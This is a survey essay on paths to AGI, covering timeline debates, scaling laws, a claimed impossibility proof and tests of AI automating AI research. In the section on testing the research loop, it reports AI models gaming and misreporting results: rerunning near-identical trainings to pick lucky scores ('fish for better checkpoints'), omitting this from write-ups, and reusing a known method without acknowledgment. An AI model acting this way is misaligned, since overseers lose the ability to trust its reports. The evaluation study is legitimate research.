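Even a program with the right idea needs time to reach AGI. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025), Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard argued that language models would not reach AGI, and that a new approach would be extremely unlikely to go from conception to working AGI in that time. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubts that language models will reach AGI, but he rejected the argument about new approaches.

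Byrnes argued that most people in 2018 would have called the progress of language models by 2025 extremely unlikely too. In 2018, the approach amounted to a paper or two. By 2025, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes added that the next approach could move faster, because computing power and software tools are much better now. Another commenter objected that many of those tools are designed for today's methods.

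Bouchard replied that the models of 2025 were not AGI, and that even people who expected them to become AGI thought it would take another two to seven years. On their own view, then, the whole process takes 9 to 14 years. Bouchard also offered two longer comparisons:

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Early language models of the current kind, 2018 | The language models of 2025 | 7 |
| Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, 1970 | AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition, 2011 | 41 |
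| The first mathematical model of neural networks, 1943 | AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 |

(AlexNet actually won its famous contest in 2012.)

None of these cases ends in AGI, so none of them measures the period in dispute. They also involve the same family of methods. The language models of 2025 are neural networks trained with backpropagation, so one could say that they took 7, 55 or 82 years, depending on which idea counts as the founding one.

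Byrnes and Bouchard were also timing different things. Byrnes agreed that getting from the *first* obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years, but the right idea may already be ten years old, in papers that hardly anyone reads. The relevant period for preparation starts when the program produces something impressive enough for people to notice, and Byrnes guessed that AGI would follow in zero to two years. Bouchard thought the timing was basically unknowable because it depends on an idea nobody has identified.

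If the timing of AGI is unknowable, though, that can't support a probability below 0.1%. Davidson thought it would be hard to justify a first-year chance below 1 in 3,000, and even that figure gives 0.2% over seven years. Bouchard needed strong evidence from the state of AI to go lower. Part of that evidence was a prediction that AI agents would not improve rapidly at practical tasks, which proved wrong when Remote Labor Index scores later rose.

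Byrnes's guess of zero to two years is also weakly supported. GPT-3 impressed many people in 2020, and six years later people still disagree about whether its successors are AGI. The guess could be right for a different kind of system, but no past case supports it.

An assessor rarely needs to know when a program was founded. A forecast of when an existing program will reach AGI is better based on its current abilities and measured rate of progress. An estimate of how much warning a new program would give should start from its first impressive result and allow for AGI following in either a couple of years or a couple of decades.

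### How large a chance is "reasonable"

People have used "a reasonable chance" for very different probabilities. In 2016, Christiano saw a reasonable chance, which he specified as more than 10%, that developers would build prosaic AGI. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Byrnes told Bouchard that he wouldn't have argued with an estimate of "less than 20%" for a new approach within seven years.

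People can agree on how probable something is even if only some of them call it "unlikely". A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* discusses a survey in which 76% of experts called it unlikely that the current approach would lead to AGI. Most of those experts could still give it a chance of 10% or more, which the commenter considers more than enough to justify working on the risks.

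There is nothing special about 10%. The right threshold depends on what someone would do with the answer. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs $C$, that arriving unprepared would do harm $L$, and that preparation would prevent a fraction $r$ of that harm. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, if the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{rL}$$

If a research program's success would cause $1 trillion of harm, and a government can prevent a tenth of that harm by spending $1 billion now, the spending is worthwhile when the program has more than a 1% chance of success. An investor who would turn $1 billion into $5 billion if the program succeeds, and lose everything otherwise, needs a chance of more than 20%. A 5% chance is therefore high enough for the government to prepare but too low for the investor to invest.

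The formula is unreliable at very low probabilities. If the possible harm is large enough, the formula will justify spending on a one-in-a-billion chance, which nobody can distinguish from one in a trillion. The methods above are too rough to help, since a modest change in the starting assumptions moved the ten-year figure from 9% to 37%. That range is precise enough for a government whose threshold is 1%, but the investor, whose threshold lies inside it, would have to examine the particular program much more closely.

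## Scaling up language models as a route to AGI

Scaling language models is the best-funded research program aimed at AGI. Its core idea is that a large neural network, trained first to predict text and then on tasks, keeps becoming more generally capable as developers give it more computing power and data. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that human-level AGI, once far-fetched speculation, is now a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Most of those organisations are pursuing it by scaling language models.

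People make two claims about scaling language models to AGI. **Scaling alone** is the claim that the methods of late 2026 would reach AGI if developers added nothing but more computing power, data and parameters. **Scaling with continued invention** is the claim that language models will reach AGI if researchers also keep improving the methods, as they have so far. The second claim is much more plausible but harder to refute, because supporters can count any new method as part of the program after it works. A fair rule is to count an invention only if the resulting system still gets most of its ability from a network that learned to predict human-made data.

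### The method

Developers build these systems in four steps:

1. **Pretraining.** The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This gives it broad knowledge.
2. **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** The model makes many attempts at a maths problem or a programming task, and a program checks the results to decide which attempts to reward.
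3. **More computation when answering.** The model reasons at length before it replies, or makes several attempts and picks one.
4. **Tools.** The developers let the model run code, search the web and keep notes in files.

### What ten times the computing power buys

The best-known scaling law covers only pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

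$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the prediction error, or loss. It is the average over all tokens of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra error from having too small a network, and the third is from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

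Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

$$1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.937$$

Training compute is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the two about equally, so ten times the compute means multiplying each by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The two avoidable terms shrink by factors of $10^{0.17}$ and $10^{0.14}$:

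$$1.69+0.056+0.118\approx1.865$$

Ten times the compute therefore removes about 29% of the avoidable error. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Another tenfold increase removes a similar share of what is left, so halving the avoidable error takes about 100 times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the law in 2024 and got noticeably different constants, but in their fit a tenfold increase still removes about a third of the avoidable error.

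### Why lower error is not the same as more ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token proof decides whether the argument works. A model that raises its probability for that token from 10% to 90% has learned something important, but its average loss on the proof falls by only $\ln 9/1000$, or about 0.002. The tenfold increase in compute above lowered the loss by 0.072, and a model could achieve the same reduction by learning more surnames and product codes, without getting any better at proofs.

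Ability can also change suddenly while the loss changes smoothly. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent leaps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring rules like this.

So we can't calculate from the formula how much compute AGI needs. Genewein and colleagues describe the range of possibilities. Exponential growth in compute would produce only steady progress if each new ability takes exponentially more compute, but exponential progress if abilities grow in proportion to compute. They conclude that nobody can yet give a definitive answer.

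### The record of predictions

The program's predictions about loss have been very accurate. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss fell along smooth curves as models, data and compute grew, and some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. GPT-3, released later that year, extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

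Kaplan and colleagues wrongly advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger networks and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a smaller network trained on more data would do better. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In Lakatos's terms, this correction was progressive because it led to a new prediction that came true.

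The second adjustment, training models to reason at length, was much larger. Scaling up pretraining had hardly raised scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, and they jumped only when OpenAI added long reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The gains of the next two years supported this. But the early scaling papers did not predict that language models would need a second kind of training, so this episode supports scaling with continued invention and counts against scaling alone.

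Supporters often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. The essay gives no dates, so it's hard to score as a forecast, but later events fit it well. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, GPT-6 Astra running general-purpose software outscored its predecessor running software built around researchers' own method for learning games.

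Sutton, however, does not think the essay supports language models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that systems that learn from experience will overtake them. If he is right, scaling language models will be another example of building in human knowledge. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly addresses his objection, because the model learns from whether its attempts succeed, but that learning stops when training ends.

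Predictions about AGI itself are much harder to score. In a 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the trends and called it strikingly plausible that models could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. That prediction is unresolved. Models can now do software tasks that take a person a week, but they fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the general weakness in this record. The rule that more compute improves performance holds in settings close to those where researchers established it, unlike the law of gravity, which people worked out for falling objects but which also holds for the Moon. A scaling law for next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would do a job.

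### What researchers think

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

This is good evidence that most researchers doubted scaling alone. It's much weaker evidence about scaling with continued invention, since a respondent could expect AGI from next year's improvements to language models and still call current approaches insufficient. The respondents also answered before GPT-5 was released.

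Expert opinion in this field can change quickly. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Todd found that experts have also tended to underestimate progress since then, so the 76% figure is a reason for some doubt, but not a conclusive one.

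### Six obstacles

Critics of scaling often list six abilities that they think more computing power will not provide. Their strongest argument is that developing these abilities requires basic research, so nobody can extend a trend line to predict when researchers will succeed.

**Continual learning** means learning from experience after training. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, whatever the model's size. Updating them on new material is risky because networks tend to lose what they learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Language models keep notes instead. Astra took notes good enough for it to master a new game, but Epoch AI reported in July, before Astra came out, that models barely improved with practice at a complex board game. The lack of continual learning is the most serious of the six obstacles, because a worker who never improves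 with experience could not do most jobs as well as a typical professional.

**Data efficiency** means learning from few examples. Critics object that scaling inherently makes this worse, because the method calls for more data at every step. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) proposed that AI researchers instead aim for systems that learn tasks from as little data as people need. The gap is still enormous. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, while the organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models that learn from child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *The New Associationism* (2026) defends AI as a possible model of human learning but concedes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any human encounters.

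Once trained, though, the models can learn some new things very quickly. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. If pretraining happens once and every copy benefits, its inefficiency is mostly a cost to the developer. It's a real obstacle only in areas where little data exists, such as a company's unwritten habits or a new branch of science.

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that if language models disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be **reliability**. Critics point out that each further reduction in errors takes more compute than the last. If failures fell as slowly as the avoidable error in the scaling law, cutting them from 10% to 0.1% would take 13 tenfold increases in compute, which nobody could afford. But failure rates on actual tasks don't have to follow the scaling law. METR found that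 the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time has grown about as fast as the length they complete half the time, so models are becoming more reliable at tasks of a given length. However, many jobs require at least 99% reliability on long tasks, which nobody has measured.

**Hierarchical planning** means breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into still smaller ones. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping around an obstacle. Critics doubt that a system that produces one token at a time can learn this, because nothing in the text marks where one subgoal ends and the next begins.

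Evidence from 2026 counts heavily against this objection, at least for software. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated Bun, a programming tool with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. No system could do that without dividing up the work. However, the original program specified the result exactly, and planning is harder when the goal is vague, as it was when METR asked models to design useful AI evaluations.

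**Learning from video** matters because much of what people know about objects and space comes from watching and moving. Text uses a limited set of tokens, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. A video has far too many possible next frames for this, and most of them differ in unimportant details such as the position of a leaf. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, concludes that current systems do not understand the physical world, and has said they are not as smart as a house cat.

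Scaling has nevertheless produced some progress in learning from video. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Veo 3, a video-generation model, could trace the edges of objects and solve simple mazes without being trained specifically for either task. Nguyen notes that researchers still disagree about whether such models contain even a partial model of the world. There is less evidence of progress here than on planning. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI, since a system that learned little from video could still do nearly any desk job but couldn't work as a plumber.

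**Generalisation** means handling situations unlike those in the training data. Critics argue that a larger model only covers more situations and will still fail outside them. This argument was strong when language models scored near zero on unfamiliar puzzles, but it is much weaker now that they can learn games without instructions and solve open problems in mathematics. The remaining concern is work without checkable answers.

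Two of the six, planning and generalisation, have been much less of a barrier than critics expected. Models have become more reliable, but not reliable enough for many jobs. Continual learning has changed the least. Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so the critics were partly right that bigger pretrained models would not be enough, but wrong to infer that further progress would need a fundamentally different kind of system.

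### A claimed proof that it cannot work

A much stronger objection is that learning human-like intelligence from data is mathematically infeasible. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). If they are right, neither scaling nor any other method of learning from examples of human behaviour can work.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of a situation $s$ and what a person does in it, $b$. The examples come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

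$$\text{success rate of }A\;\ge\;\frac{k}{m}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible behaviours and $k$ is the number that people might show in any one situation, so $k/m$ is the success rate of a random guess. The margin over chance, $\epsilon(n)$, where $n$ is the length of the situation's description, can be very small, but it cannot shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and she doesn't have to succeed every time. These conditions seem very generous, which makes the claimed result striking.

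The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a string of bits and $y$ is a single bit. They know that either some short program predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and they have to find out which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this kind of problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

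The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour.
3. Run it several times and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

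The second step fails. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, whereas the puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is highly structured; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit that structure yet fail completely on the puzzle, so no contradiction follows. The appendix to the original paper assumes a method that works "regardless of the distribution". The proof does show that no such method exists, but computer scientists already knew that some simple functions are infeasible to learn from examples.

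Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for a set of photographs". Every step stays the same, so the proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but AlexNet did so with great success in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

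One might try to repair the argument by saying that people can follow any algorithm, so human behaviour contains arbitrarily hard patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Including what they write down in the data may make the pattern easy to learn, while leaving it out may make the task unfair, like predicting coded messages without the key. A successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to show that no learning method has built-in tendencies suited to that behaviour, as some image-recognition networks have for photographs.

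Hirahara's paper suggests another weakness. In its hard cases, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations easily finds a rule that fits the examples. The hard part is finding out whether that rule can be compressed into a much shorter program. An engineer allowed a program slightly longer than the description of one situation could handle those cases easily, and today's models are far larger than that.

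#### Which assumption the proof needs

NP-hardness shows that a problem is infeasible only if we assume that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. P is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. BPP is like P, except that the algorithm may make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer.

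Hirahara's proof and Ingenia's learning method both use randomness, so the argument must assume that NP is not contained in BPP. This assumption implies that P differs from NP, and might be stronger. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists both assumptions behind arguments of this type and notes that they are widely believed but unproven.

The argument does not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. According to that hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem in NP, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Other researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The new algorithm runs in less than exponential time, but not in polynomial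 time. The result does not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, so it does not affect Ingenia's theorem.

The claimed refutation of ETH undercuts some of the language around the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to realistic situations would take "an *astronomical* amount of resources". The assumption about NP and BPP guarantees only that the time grows faster than any polynomial, which could be much slower than exponential growth. The refutation changes nothing in practice yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that would fit in a computer.

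Guerzhoy adds a more general reason to doubt that AGI is computationally infeasible. Evolution, a physical process, produced people, who have human-level language. If producing such a system is computationally infeasible, then either our evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident or P equals NP. This is a good argument against strict impossibility, but it's poor evidence that AGI is near, because evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet's resources. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI infeasible.

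### How long the inputs can keep growing

Genewein and colleagues break down the past decade's growth in "effective compute" into three parts. Each year, computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grew about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third, which is equivalent to a threefold increase in compute. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase. More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as sixfold a year.

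The supply of AI chips may now be growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. For a while, developers can devote a larger share of their chips to a single training run, but in the long run training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips.

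Continuing these rates for five years, and applying the scaling law from Chinchilla's starting point, gives the following:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Growth in five years | Avoidable error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's recent rate, methods frozen | 2.5× | 98× | 50% |
| The past decade's rate, methods frozen | 3.75× | 740× | 37% |
| Epoch AI's recent rate, methods improving 3× a year | 7.5× | 24,000× | 22% |
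| The past decade's rate, methods improving 3× a year | 11.25× | 180,000× | 16% |

Five years of scaling alone bring two or three tenfold increases, or four or five if researchers keep inventing better methods. The table covers only prediction error, so it can't show which row would be enough for AGI, but it shows that better methods contribute about as much as more and better chips.

Data may run short sooner than chips. In the second row, developers would need about 27 times as much text, or nearly 1,000 trillion tokens if they start from Qwen3's 36 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think that models may overcome this shortage by training on data they generate through practice. That works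 well when a program can check the results, but it's much less clear how a model could generate reliable training data for management or diplomacy.

### How the program does on each criterion

| Criterion | Scaling alone | Scaling with continued invention |
|---|---|---|
| Could somebody run it today? | Yes | Mostly, though continual learning may need an idea that nobody has had |
| Can people list the obstacles? | Yes, but continual learning has hardly improved | Yes, and several have shrunk since 2024 |
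| Have they measured the returns? | Very well for prediction error, poorly for useful work | Only as trends over time, with several causes mixed together |
| Did advance predictions come true? | Yes for prediction error, but not for unfamiliar puzzles | Mostly, and recent forecasts were too cautious |
| Are there enough resources? | Probably not, because human-written text runs short | For several more years, if investment holds up |

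Scaling alone probably does not have a reasonable chance of reaching AGI. It would have to produce continual learning in models whose parameters never change after training, within two or three tenfold increases in compute. Notes might be enough for continual learning, so the chance isn't zero, but the scaling laws give no reason to expect this.

Scaling with continued invention has a reasonable chance of reaching AGI, meaning a more than 10% chance of producing a system by 2036 that can do any desk job as well as a typical professional. The illustrative estimates for the whole field ranged from 9% to 37%, and most of that probability belongs to this program because nearly all the evidence of recent progress comes from its systems. Genewein and colleagues report that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small improvements instead of a few breakthroughs. Money and effort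 can produce small improvements fairly predictably. If such improvements are enough to achieve continual learning, 10% is much too low, but if it needs a breakthrough, the program could keep producing better models for years without reaching AGI by 2036.

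## Using AI to do AI research as a route to AGI

If continual learning needs an idea that nobody has had, one response is to build a system that can look for that idea. Unlike supporters of other programs, supporters of automated AI research don't have to know what current systems lack. They only have to build systems good enough at research to find out, and they can start from today's language models.

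The leading AI companies say they are trying to automate AI research. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If each generation of AI builds a successor that is better at research, the result is recursive self-improvement.

### The loop

1. **Propose.** Choose a question and an idea that might help, such as a new training method.
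2. **Implement.** Write the code.
3. **Run.** Train one model with the change and one without it.
4. **Judge.** Decide whether the difference is real, and whether it will hold in a much larger model.
5. **Keep.** Build the change into the next model, or drop it and propose something else.

AI now does much of the work of implementing experiments. Most people at the leading labs code entirely through AI systems, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Computing power limits how fast experiments run, because writing the code faster doesn't shorten a training run. Proposing and judging experiments is limited by human judgement, unless AI can supply that too.

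How far AI can speed up the whole loop therefore depends on how much of it is engineering. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* takes the optimistic view that much of AI research is software engineering. Epoch AI has made a first attempt to list everything that researchers at a leading AI company do. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, with each task rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

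### Why faster coding helps less than it seems

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent coding. If AI doubles the speed of coding, that part takes two and a half weeks and the whole project takes seven and a half, so overall speed rises by a third.

In general, if AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast,

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

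| Speed of the automated work | If it was 50% of the total | If it was 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.82× |
| 10× | 1.82× | 5.3× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 10× |

Even instant coding would only double the speed of this project. To go further, AI has to take over more kinds of work.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which they may not. When code takes little effort to write, they can try ideas that once took too much labour, or write better tools to get more out of each experiment. When a reader raised Amdahl's law, Import AI accepted that it might apply but expected people to improve the quality of the work AI can't yet do.

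### Testing the whole loop

The most direct test is whether AI can invent something that people have already invented, without having seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access, and had to find a new training method that beat a strong existing one.

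On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time, the part of the method that counted achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have copied even that part from earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good by luck. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would therefore have to check all of the research, which would use up some of the time AI saved.

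Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also scored below the original, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So the missing idea was only part of the problem, because the models also had trouble making a known idea work.

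This is a hard test, because SDPO is a published success and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not match it either. The test also covers only one invention. Still, a program that relies on AI to find missing ideas must eventually pass tests like this.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no single score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full internet access. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

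The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software produced nearly all of the same failures.

The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, so having ideas was not the main problem. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

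The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. But the unspent budget and the early retreat are visible in the logs, so they don't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

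Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. AI research is easier to score than most work because researchers can train the new model and test it. But somebody still has to choose a measure worth improving and notice when a gain on it is meaningless. METR's staff found the AI evaluations that models designed in November useless, so models are not yet good at choosing what to measure.

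### A measured speedup at Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. The best evidence that it already does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

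Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

There are several reasons for caution:

- **The figure depends on the analysis.** Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.
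- **Outsiders can't check most of the evidence.** Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers.
- **Something else may have caused the speedup.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that compute for *experiments* is a likely driver. Researchers with more chips can test more ideas, whether or not AI helps them.

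Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company described the speedup from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered a higher figure plausible.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

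OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports the company's own measurements of how much its staff use AI agents, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how its models score on a capabilities index. Only the index measures progress, since a lab can change more code and run more experiments without learning more.

METR's finding is compatible with the failures in the direct tests. Suppose AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup in research progress, and coding used to take half the time. If only coding got faster, Amdahl's law implies that it would have to be about 5.7 times as fast, which is possible while people still do all the judging. But overall progress could never be more than twice as fast, however fast coding became. A doubling of speed therefore does not by itself show that AI is close to running the research loop without people.

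### Forecasts of full automation in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. That is close to the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI, since $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. They stress that this effect is bigger than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power.

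The forecasters consider two milestones. A **superhuman AI researcher** is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. **Top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. All of the forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

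| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
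| Keep only runs of their full model that show a 1.7× speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among the dates makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because several methods depend on data from one company. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. If the true acceleration were 1.4 instead of 2, attributing 80% of it to AI would give a speedup of only $1.4^{0.8}\approx1.3$.

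A speedup this large (1.7 or more) by November also had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own August model. The forecasters concluded that the model predicted progress that was too slow, but a result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

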